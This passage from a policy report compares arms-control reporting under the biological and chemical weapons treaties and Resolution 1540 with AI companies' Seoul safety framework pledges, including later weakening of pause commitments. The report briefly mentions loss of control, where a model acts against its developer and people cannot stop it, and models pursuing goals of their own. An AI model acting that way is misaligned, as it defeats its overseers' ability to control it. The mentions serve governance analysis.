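These figures are bleak, and those for all parties could be worse, because the workshop probably drew the more interested governments. But a contact point's job is to prepare a report. The people who study foreign laboratories may work in a defence ministry or an intelligence agency, and the ISU didn't ask them. Some of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees had reviewed reports, and explained that even a rich government can't study them all, so it concentrates on those from its neighbours or from countries it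 suspects, or on a single form that interests it.

Registration on the ISU's platform is another, rougher indication of who reads the reports. By August 2025, the platform had more than 440 registered users from 126 of the parties. A state needs a registered user to open restricted reports there, so about 63 parties, a third of the total, had nobody who could read them on the platform. It had also recorded more than 34,000 page views, but that count includes visits to upload reports or look at the statistics.

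Low readership also gives states a reason not to report. Shearer and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which governments doubt that anyone uses the reports, so they put less effort into them or don't send them, which makes the reports less useful. A few governments could reverse this by reading the reports and asking questions, but most of the benefit would go to others rather than to those that started.

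### Who could check them

The Implementation Support Unit (ISU) has a mandate only to count the reports and pass them on, though it would be the obvious choice to review them because its staff know the forms best.

A government that finds something odd in another's report can ask about it privately. A few delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they had done so, but this seems to be rare, and the answer doesn't help anyone else with the same question. The treaty also provides for formal consultations between parties, but these are out of proportion to a minor omission such as a missing floor area, and a state might take the request as an accusation. Trapp (2011), in *Review ... and what next?*, observed that transparency also requires somebody to analyse the reports and get questions answered, and that this part of the system "remains opaque", which is still a fair description fifteen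 years later.

Independent researchers have also assessed the reporting system, including Marie Chevrier in 1998 and Iris Hunger and Shen Dingli in 2011. In 2024, Shearer and colleagues cited both assessments for weaknesses they still found, including patchy reports and restricted access. Independent researchers can compare a report with scientific papers, company websites and satellite images without worrying about offending an ally. But they can only check public reports, and the governments that publish theirs are probably not the ones that most need checking.

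The working group has considered slightly expanding the ISU's role. Under the chair's draft that the parties debated in August 2025, the ISU would compile factual information from the reports. Switzerland wanted it to go beyond statistics and describe trends and problems. Panama liked the idea but worried about the cost and the mixture of languages. Iran asked where the information would come from and insisted that it not come from open sources.

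Iran's condition would limit ISU staff to the reports themselves. They could notice that a laboratory had disappeared from a country's list or that two answers contradicted each other, but not that a laboratory had never been listed. Governments have some reason to be cautious about outside sources, since press stories and open databases can be wrong and a hostile state could plant a false one, but a report is much easier to test against outside evidence than against itself.

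Another proposal is for the parties to discuss the reports together. In the ISU's survey, 77 per cent saw value in this. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them favoured discussing reports that they hardly ever or never open. Those answers can be consistent, because a scheduled meeting would give them a reason to read the reports, and they could divide up the work. Shearer and colleagues' interviewees wanted any such process to be friendly and informal, because states that expect an audit may stop reporting. However, a discussion that friendly may fail to deal with a suspicious report.

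### The case for keeping them

Stiefel and colleagues call the reports "necessary but insufficient" for confidence that states are obeying the treaty. Many diplomats who work with the reports would agree. They generally told Shearer and colleagues, who were themselves more critical of the results so far, that the reports contribute to their purpose.

The best argument for reporting is that compiling a report is useful to the government that does it. Delegates said that the work had helped them build contacts in other agencies and spot gaps in their own laws, especially when they compared themselves with other states. A government gets most of this benefit even if nobody in Geneva reads the report. In principle it could do the same work privately, but an international deadline gives the official in charge a reason to press ministries that don't reply.

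Delegates from poorer countries also valued the reports as a way to look for partners and assistance, and donors can use them to see which countries lack a law or a laboratory. This use is modest, but it doesn't require anyone to detect a lie, and improving cooperation was one of the two aims the parties set in 1986.

Reporting every year probably does more to reduce suspicion than any single report. Someone who follows a neighbour's reports for ten years will notice when a laboratory doubles in size or a biodefence budget jumps, and the cover sheet gives the name of an official to call. A government that has answered routine questions for years may also find an awkward one easier to accept. All of this depends on somebody following the reports, and only about four of the officials at the Geneva workshop said they regularly did.

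## Mandatory reporting on chemical weapons and under Resolution 1540

Governments can address patchy voluntary reporting by making it a legal duty, as some have begun to do for AI developers. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a good test of this remedy because its declarations are compulsory, it has nearly the same members as the BWC, and it deals with a similar threat.

The CWC's reporting record is better than the BWC's, but weaker than one might expect from a binding treaty with inspectors. About a quarter of the states that submit yearly declarations on their chemical industry do so late. Exporters and importers also disagree about most of the larger trades in listed chemicals. The CWC's main advantage seems to be that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can find such problems, while under the BWC they would probably go unnoticed.

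### What states must declare

Article VI of the CWC covers the civilian chemical industry. Many ordinary products contain chemicals that could also go into a weapon, so the treaty sorts those of concern into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that laboratories still handle in small amounts for research, medicine and protection. Schedule 2 contains highly toxic chemicals and ingredients that pose a significant risk, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities but that could serve as weapons.

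States declare how much of these chemicals they produce and trade, and for some of them how much they process or consume. They must also list other plants that make organic chemicals, because similar equipment could make dangerous ones. At the end of 2024, 80 states had declared 5,502 facilities, of which 4,617 were such plants and only 28 handled Schedule 1 chemicals (OPCW, 2025).

Companies report to a national authority, the government office responsible for the treaty, which combines their figures and sends them to the OPCW. The main declaration covers the previous calendar year and is due on 31 March, two weeks before BWC reports are due. States with the more sensitive plants must also send forecasts for the coming year, by 2 October for Schedule 1 facilities and by 1 November for Schedule 2 and 3 sites.

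### Late and missing declarations

In 2025, 76 states sent their declarations on the previous year by the deadline, and another 25 sent theirs over the following twelve months, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). About 75 per cent of the declarations were therefore on time, almost the same share as in 2024, when 76 of 102 states met the deadline. In 2026, 72 states met it.

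The percentage of states that declare on time depends on when the OPCW counts, because an early count leaves out the states that declare last. At the end of May 2025, it calculated that 83 per cent of the states with something to declare had been on time. By March 2026, seven more of these states had sent their declarations, which lowered the figure to 77 per cent.

In 2025, Belgium missed the deadline by one day, Ireland by two and Singapore by four. Others were much later. Kuwait's declaration for 2024 reached the OPCW on 30 March 2026, one day before the next one was due. All four countries are rich, so a lack of money is not a convincing explanation. The OPCW (2026) attributes some of the delays to the use of diplomatic pouches, which many governments have traditionally relied on because declarations can contain classified information. It has built a secure electronic system as an alternative,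 and 43 states used it to submit their declarations for 2024.

States are more punctual with their forecasts. Of the 41 states that sent one for their Schedule 2 and 3 sites in 2026, only Belgium and Türkiye were late. This may be because fewer states have such sites, and those that do tend to have large chemical industries and experienced officials.

A state that misses the deadline faces no fine. Each January, the OPCW reminds every member of the date and offers help to national authorities that struggle to work out what to declare. After the deadline, it writes to states that declared something the year before but have now sent nothing. It contacted eight such states in 2025, according to its report to the Executive Council, *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), which also lists the date each state's declaration arrived. For a government that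 cares about its reputation, being listed as late is probably the most unpleasant consequence.

Much of this procedure follows a November 2007 decision in which the Executive Council asked states to declare on time and to warn the OPCW early if they expected difficulties. Few states give such warnings. Only Denmark did so by the 2025 deadline, although 21 states with something to declare were late. In 2026, Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore did so.

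The decision's effect on punctuality is harder to judge. The OPCW reports that punctuality has improved since 2020, but that was the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and recovery from the disruption would explain the improvement at least as well as a decision from 2007. Even if the decision helped, about a quarter of declarations are still late.

The CWC's 75 per cent leaves out the states that sent nothing, so it isn't comparable with the 36 per cent of BWC parties that reported on time in 2025. Of all 193 CWC members, 39 per cent sent a declaration by the 2025 deadline and 52 per cent had sent one a year later, which is lower than the 60 per cent of BWC parties that reported in 2024. But comparing shares of all members is unfair to the CWC, because a member with no relevant chemicals or plants doesn't have to send a yearly declaration, while every BWC party is asked for a report.

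A better measure is the share of states probably required to submit a declaration that did so. By the end of May 2025, 83 states had declared relevant activities, and the OPCW had found only eight others that appeared to be required to. By March 2026, seven more states with relevant activities had declared them. Nearly all states with known chemical plants therefore probably submit declarations, whereas only about a third of BWC parties report every year.

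The legal duty doesn't fully explain this. States with a chemical industry are on average richer and better staffed than states without one, and they would probably report more reliably under any system. Some governments also neglect reporting under both treaties. Kuwait has rarely reported under the BWC either. Tonga had never reported under the BWC by 2021, and in May 2025 it was the only CWC member that had never sent the initial industry declaration that the treaty requires.

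For 2024, 92 CWC members sent nothing. Most of them presumably had nothing to declare, but a government that had failed to ask its companies, or that was hiding a plant, would look the same. The treaty doesn't require a state to confirm that it has nothing to declare, though 11 states did so voluntarily. The BWC's cover form is better designed in this respect because it has a "nothing to declare" box.

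### What inspectors find

The OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites in 2024. It recorded no uncertainties about compliance, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. After 108 inspections, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration. Three other visits turned out to be unnecessary because errors in the declarations had made the plants appear subject to inspection.

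So more than half of the inspections found something missing from the declaration, even though the declaration was mandatory and the state knew inspectors might come. The results were similar in 2023, when inspectors asked for more information after 116 of 196 visits (OPCW, 2024). Most of these gaps are probably minor. Nobody knows how many similar gaps the BWC's laboratory forms contain, because nobody visits the laboratories to check.

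Inspectors visit only a small share of the plants each year. In 2024 they visited 39 per cent of the Schedule 1 facilities open to inspection and 18 per cent of the Schedule 2 sites, but only 3 per cent of the Schedule 3 sites and 3 per cent of the other chemical plants. At that rate, they would visit each of these other plants about once every 32 years on average. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year.

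### Comparing exports with imports

The OPCW can also check some CWC declarations without sending inspectors. When a listed chemical crosses a border between two members, both the exporting and the importing government must declare it if the yearly quantity is large enough, so the OPCW can compare the two figures. The BWC has nothing similar, because a laboratory or biodefence programme has no trading partner abroad that must report the same thing.

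For 2023, states declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, counting a year's trade in one chemical between two countries as one transfer. The two countries' declarations didn't match for 567 of these transfers (70 per cent), involving 89 states. For 2022, they didn't match for 592 of 835 transfers (71 per cent).

Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues (2025) calculated the rate for each year since 2017 in *MATCH 2.0*, a report for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. The rate was 66 per cent in 2017 and has not been lower since. They received their 2023 figure, 75 per cent, from the OPCW in January 2025, before it published the lower count. These percentages count transfers, not tonnes, so they do not show what share of the chemicals, if any, has gone missing.

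Most of the known causes are innocent. An official may put a decimal point in the wrong place or copy the wrong identification number for a chemical. Some countries set their own thresholds or round numbers differently. A company may not realise that a product such as a flame retardant is a mixture containing a listed chemical. When goods pass through a third country, one company may report where the payment came from while the other reports where the goods came from. Some governments base their figures on export permits, which can include shipments that companies later cancelled.

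Customs unions cause another common error. Suppose a Dutch company sells a Schedule 2 flame retardant to two buyers in Portugal in the same year, 30 tonnes to the first and 20 tonnes to the second. It reports both sales, so the Netherlands declares exports of 50 tonnes. The first buyer reports its 30 tonnes. The second, a small plastics firm, has never dealt with customs on goods from inside the European Union. It assumes the purchase wasn't an import and reports nothing, so Portugal declares imports of only 30 tonnes.

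In the summer, the OPCW tells both governments that their figures differ by 20 tonnes. The declarations contain only yearly totals, so officials have to check with the companies to find which shipment caused the gap. When they reach the plastics firm, Portugal corrects its figure to 50 tonnes. If the October buyer had instead been a front company that deliberately reported nothing and passed the chemical on to a weapons maker, the OPCW would have started with the same two figures, 50 and 30 tonnes.

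There are more than 500 mismatches a year, so a suspicious one could easily go unnoticed among the clerical errors. Resolving one can take from several months to more than a year. Some national authorities can contact their foreign counterparts directly, while others have to go through embassies and sometimes never get an answer. The treaty requires governments to declare their trade but doesn't explicitly require them to resolve mismatches.

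The check also has gaps that better bookkeeping wouldn't close. Seven members declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three states outside the treaty in 2023, and those states had no duty to declare the imports. Two governments cooperating on a secret programme could also agree on the same false figure.

Schedule 1 chemicals show that the figures can match. Governments must notify the OPCW of each shipment in advance, and the sending and receiving countries both reported 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. These are small shipments between specialist laboratories, so industry could hardly do the same for more than half a million tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals a year. Still, two records of one shipment are much easier to compare than two yearly totals that officials have compiled from many companies' reports.

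To bring some of this precision to ordinary trade, Vestergaard and colleagues built a prototype of a shared electronic ledger. Buyer and seller would both record a sale on it, so that the software could flag any difference before either government added up its totals. Twelve national authorities, two industry organisations and the OPCW tested it with invented countries and companies. The trial showed that the software could catch common errors, but without real trade data it couldn't show how many actual mismatches would disappear.

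Some officials were wary of the idea because they worried about cybersecurity and "verification creep", meaning that governments or the OPCW would gain access to companies' individual sales when the treaty gives them only yearly totals. One critic called the exercise "balancing the books for the sake of balancing the books", since a smuggler would not enter a sale in the ledger. Vestergaard and colleagues replied that removing honest errors would make suspicious cases easier to spot. That is a good reason to fix the errors, although somebody would still have to investigate the suspicious cases that remained.

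### Reports on laws and protection programmes

The CWC requires two other kinds of report that get much less scrutiny. Under Article VII, each state must tell the OPCW which laws and regulations it has adopted to carry out the treaty, such as a law making it a crime to produce a chemical weapon on its territory. Under Article X, each state must report every year on its programmes for protecting people against chemical weapons, which might cover gas masks, detectors and antidotes. This report closely resembles the BWC's form on biodefence research, and governments have a similar reason to say little in it, because a full account of a country's defences could help an attacker find the gaps.

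States are legally required to submit both reports, but the OPCW has no routine way to check them. No foreign government holds a matching record, as it does for exports, and inspectors don't visit countries to see whether police enforce the law. On both subjects the OPCW mainly offers assistance, much of it help with drafting laws and training for emergency services. Its annual report covers them in the chapter on international cooperation, separately from verification. This approach makes sense for states that have no law because they lack the lawyers to draft one, but it gives states that prefer to disclose little reason to change.

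A truthful report on a country's laws can also give a misleading impression of how well they work. The Stimson team found that some national authorities could compare companies' reports with customs data, while others described their own customs service as a "black box". In some countries with small chemical industries, the authority knew little about which companies traded in listed chemicals. Such a government could accurately report that it had passed the necessary law and then declare its trade inaccurately.

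### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. A new member with chemical weapons has to declare its entire programme, including the chemicals, the munitions and the plants that made them. Inspectors then check the declaration and watch the weapons being destroyed. The OPCW (2026) confirmed in May that inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

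Inspectors could confirm that the items in Syria's 2013 declaration existed and that Syria destroyed them, but they had more trouble establishing whether the declaration was complete. In 2014, the OPCW set up a special team to examine it, and the team soon found gaps. By the end of 2024, Syria had amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities, a substantial number of munitions, and activities involving six chemical warfare agents.

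The team raised 26 issues over this period and considered only seven of them resolved. One issue concerned a plant that, according to Syria, had never produced a particular chemical warfare agent. The OPCW found the agent in large storage containers at the plant, and Syria couldn't adequately explain how it had got there. Inspectors could not have obtained this kind of evidence from a form, because they needed access to a site, a sample and a laboratory.

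Syria could still obstruct them. Between April 2021 and October 2023, the team held no full round of consultations with Syrian officials, mainly because Syria refused a visa to its lead technical expert. The suspension of Syria's rights in April 2021 had no quick effect on its cooperation. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the suspension covered voting and holding office. At the end of 2024, the OPCW still concluded that Syria's declaration "cannot be considered accurate and complete".

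The OPCW has learned much more since Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024. The new authorities let its experts in and, in January 2026, handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. In April 2026, the OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 locations may have had some part in the weapons programme and that its experts had visited 20 of them since March 2025. In March 2026, the Security Council heard that Syria should perhaps have declared at least two of these locations and that fighting in the region had put further visits on hold (Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026).

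The visits resumed in May 2026, and a team found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The search isn't over. The OPCW's 156th monthly report on Syria is dated 24 September 2026, thirteen years after Syria joined, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents*.

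Syria's case suggests that a legal duty does not make a government honest if it is determined to hide weapons. Syria was bound by a treaty and a Security Council resolution and had inspectors on its territory, but it still left weapons out of its declarations. The inspectors could find the hidden munitions only after the government changed.

But the OPCW knew before that change that something was wrong. It began identifying specific gaps within about a year of the first declaration, made Syria admit to several of them, and repeatedly told its members that the declaration was incomplete. Its findings gave other governments a much better idea of how far to trust Syria's declaration than the BWC ever gave them about the Soviet Union's false reports.

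### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It requires every country, even those that have not joined the weapons treaties, to pass and enforce laws against such groups acquiring these weapons and to control materials that could be used to make them.

Resolution 1540's reporting provision is less strongly worded than the rest. It "calls upon" states to send a Security Council committee a first report within six months on the steps they have taken or plan to take. Later resolutions encouraged states to send further information and to draw up voluntary action plans.

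According to the committee's 2022 review, 185 of the UN's 193 members (96 per cent) had sent a first report. Only 124 (64 per cent) had sent further information, and 38 (20 per cent) had submitted an action plan.

The first figure is high for a request without a clear legal obligation. It is a total for eighteen years, so the closest comparison is with the share of states that have ever sent a BWC report, which was 81 per cent (154 of 189) in August 2025. The Security Council's authority may explain part of the difference, and fear of terrorism after the attacks of September 2001 may explain another part. Every country was also due to send the committee a first report, a single task with a deadline, so it was easy to see which reports were missing.

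CWC members have an even better record on one-off reports. All but Tonga had sent their initial declaration on industry by May 2025, and by the end of 2024, 190 of 193 members had stated whether they possessed riot control agents such as tear gas. Each state had to do the work only once, and the OPCW and its members had many years to pursue those that were late.

The fall from 185 to 124 is more worrying. The resolution set no regular date for updates, so a state that sends none is never formally late, and an official with other deadlines has little reason to begin. This seems to explain the fall better than the difficulty of the work does, because updating a report should usually be easier than writing the first one. Feakes makes the same point about BWC reports.

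The 38 action plans are weaker evidence of poor follow-up, because they were voluntary and a country that already had good laws and controls might not need one. A country without a plan may also have improved its laws and reported this to the committee in an update.

But at least 61 countries had sent a first report and nothing since. Many of their reports probably dated from the years just after 2004. Since then, a country could have developed a chemical industry or stopped enforcing the export controls it had described, and the committee would still count it among the 185 that had reported.

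## Company promises to publish AI safety frameworks

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish an AI safety framework, and four more companies joined them later. Like a first report under Resolution 1540, each framework was due once, by a fixed date, with no date for updating it. Twelve of the twenty companies have published one. Coverage is 60 per cent, the same as for the BWC in 2024, though the companies reached that level in less than a year and the states took 37 years.

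The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and also not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks within limits they had set themselves. Several have since rewritten their frameworks and weakened the second promise, but all of them still count as having published a framework.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The two governments announced the pledge, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first signatories included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI in France, Zhipu AI in China, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. They promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in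 Paris, and the deadline was 10 February 2025, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The UK government was still adding names to its list of signatories three days before the deadline.

Each company had to set thresholds in its framework at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. For example, a threshold might be the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The company had to explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. It also had to describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguards were enough to keep the risks below the thresholds, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

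The commitments let a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company judges this for itself. It should still share what it withholds with trusted bodies such as its home government, "as appropriate". It may also change its approach later if it publicly explains the change and the reasons for it.

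The text names no office to collect the frameworks, follow up on late ones or compare them, so the promises have no equivalent of the BWC's Implementation Support Unit. Nonprofits have counted the frameworks instead, chiefly METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

An earlier promise gave some reason to doubt that the companies would follow through. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

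### Who published, and when

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) records that only four companies had published a framework by September 2024. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve. Eight more had appeared in the six months around the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline and the public list of signatories had some effect. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul pledge, so the pledge can't explain those two.

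The table is based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker of all twenty signatories. Anthropic's version number is from METR's *Published company policies*, and OpenAI's is from a later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Signatory | First published | Met the deadline? | Latest version listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | 3.4 |
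| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes | 3.0 |
| Magic | July 2024 | Yes | Original |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | By March 2025 | Probably | Original |
| xAI | February 2025 | Draft only | August 2025 |
| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | Doubtful | Original |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices only | No | None |
| Samsung | Framework for on-device AI only | No | None |
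| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Nothing | No | None |

Some of these versions may be out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing and updating fuller frameworks.

Four companies certainly met the deadline. An earlier edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed NVIDIA as missing after xAI had released its draft, so NVIDIA was probably a little late. If the six companies marked "probably" were on time, ten of the twenty signatories (50 per cent) met the deadline with a finished framework. Only 36 per cent of BWC parties reported on time in 2025.

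That comparison makes the companies look better than they should, because a state is supposed to submit a BWC report every April, while a company only had to publish a framework once. Even so, the companies' 60 per cent is well below the 81 per cent of BWC parties that have ever reported and the 96 per cent of UN members that have sent a first report under Resolution 1540. The companies have had only twenty months since their deadline, while the states had decades, but there is little sign of latecomers catching up. METR's count reached twelve in March 2025, and in the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish full frameworks.

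Coverage also depends on which companies are counted. Adding IBM's and Samsung's documents would raise it to 70 per cent. The calculation excludes the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek because they never signed. Of the nine leading companies in the 2026 index, five (56 per cent) have published a framework.

Lack of staff is a poor excuse for IBM or Samsung, which are far richer than Magic, a start-up that published seven months early. A better excuse is that the commitments apply only to frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced, so a company that trains none could reasonably think it has nothing to report. The Seoul text has no equivalent of the BWC's "nothing to declare" box, so outsiders can't tell such a company from one that ignored its promise. Mistral and Zhipu can hardly use this excuse, because the institute included both among the nine companies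 it chose for their leading models or their place in the industry.

Companies also found it easier to publish something than to publish everything the pledge required. In February 2025, the Midas Project found that most of the sixteen original signatories had not met every part of it. Its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), names Meta, xAI and Mistral.

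### What the frameworks contain

The most detailed assessment of the documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. The paper scores all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it decides which are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible.

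For each criterion, a framework could score from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary answer. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first assessed three groups and a second assessed the fourth, then two more reviewed all the scores. They published the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so a company that disputes its score can check it.

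Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and includes practices that older industries had decades to develop. A company that copied the best existing answer to every question would score 54 per cent, so most companies could roughly triple their score without developing any new practices.

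Companies that don't build the most capable models got the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, ahead of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that strict promises are easier to make when a company is unlikely to have to keep them. The second possibility is at least as plausible. The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 per cent, so that ranking warrants caution.

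The scores measure what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than that in practice. They also do not measure whether a threshold is sensible, so a company could score well for a clear, precise threshold that is far too high.

### What is most often missing

Hardly any company promises to look for dangers it hasn't already thought of. Nine of the twelve frameworks score zero on this, and the others score no more than 10 per cent. Most frameworks cover two to four known risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a team for finding new categories of risk, but the company later dropped this.

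The companies are also vague about how much risk they would accept. OpenAI clearly defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither OpenAI nor any other company gives the probability of such harm that it would tolerate, though a one-in-ten chance calls for very different decisions than a one-in-a-million chance. Other companies set their thresholds at "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful, much as the BWC's biodefence form leaves "substantial proportion" undefined.

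The frameworks are just as vague about safeguards. No company gives a figure that outsiders could check its safeguards against, such as how often attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help may succeed. The frameworks are weakest on loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it. The median score for measures against this is 6 per cent, mostly for describing research that the companies hope to do. The companies have a fair defence here, because nobody yet knows how to solve the problem.

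The companies have less excuse for weak oversight, since banks and power stations have long had risk officers and auditors. Only Anthropic describes in any detail an executive whose job is to run the framework. Seven of the twelve companies don't mention internal audit. Anthropic promises an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer only has to check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they made anyone safer. No company promises to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

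### Grades from a second assessor

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. For its 2026 index, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, four of them about safety frameworks, and gave letter grades. The table compares the 2026 framework grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and with the overall scores from Stelling and colleagues.

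| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Institute's grade, December 2025 | Institute's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | F |

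The two assessments agree on the leaders, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence. The experts used their own judgment to set the grades, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and not all of them graded every subject, so a change of one step between editions may mean little. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- with no framework to grade, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation.

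Critics can also question the graders' neutrality. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several panel members share its fears. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that, like Mistral, let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. That complaint is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral promised a framework in Seoul and then didn't publish one.

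### Changing a framework after publishing it

A safety framework describes what a company will do in future, so the company can weaken it before having to act on it. The company will still have a published framework, and METR's tracker will still list it. A state can't weaken a BWC report in this way because the report covers the past year.

xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, a model that exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds. In the same revision, xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and where it had promised to notify law enforcement immediately, it now wrote that it "may" do so. The changes could have had good reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation of them, although the Seoul text requires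 one.

Google DeepMind made subtler changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 included a threshold for a model that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 omits the number and dates and refers to "historical rates". Version 2.0 also named three internal councils that would oversee decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". These changes make it harder to tell whether the company has broken its promises, although version 3.0 also covers new risks, including manipulation and models that pursue goals of their own.

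Google DeepMind also reserved the right to consider how much risk its model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar clauses. The reasoning is that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, one more model adds little danger, and a company that holds back only falls behind a less careful rival.

Such clauses can lower everyone's standards without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose two companies promise to hold back a model until its safeguards block 99 of every 100 requests for help with a nerve agent, unless a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. A third company, which promised nothing, releases a model that blocks 90. The first company then releases one that also blocks only 90, arguing that it adds little to the danger, and the second follows. Both have kept their promises, but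 someone seeking a nerve agent who is refused by one model can now try two others.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and it became the best-known example of a company promising to pause development. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell short.

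In its pledge, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" for its own models if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the final decision.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company rebuilt the policy around two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. METR lists four later versions, which brings the total to nine, five of them from 2026.

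Unlike xAI, Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as proof that a company can revise its framework openly. Anthropic argues that if the most cautious developer stops while the others continue, the world gets the same dangerous models slightly later, from less careful companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

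In its index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its expert panel called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and urged Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0 of its framework. But a framework can evidently become more informative while committing the company to less. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- in the same index, partly because the document is comparatively detailed and promises outside audits.

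Both sides have a point, but the critics have the stronger argument about the pledge's purpose. Competition was already the obvious reason a pause would hurt the company in 2023, and a pledge to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt. Anthropic may be right that keeping the pledge would have done little good, but if so, outsiders should give less credit to the next unilateral pledge from any company. The new condition also seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, in which companies promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't bring below their thresholds, with no exception for competition.

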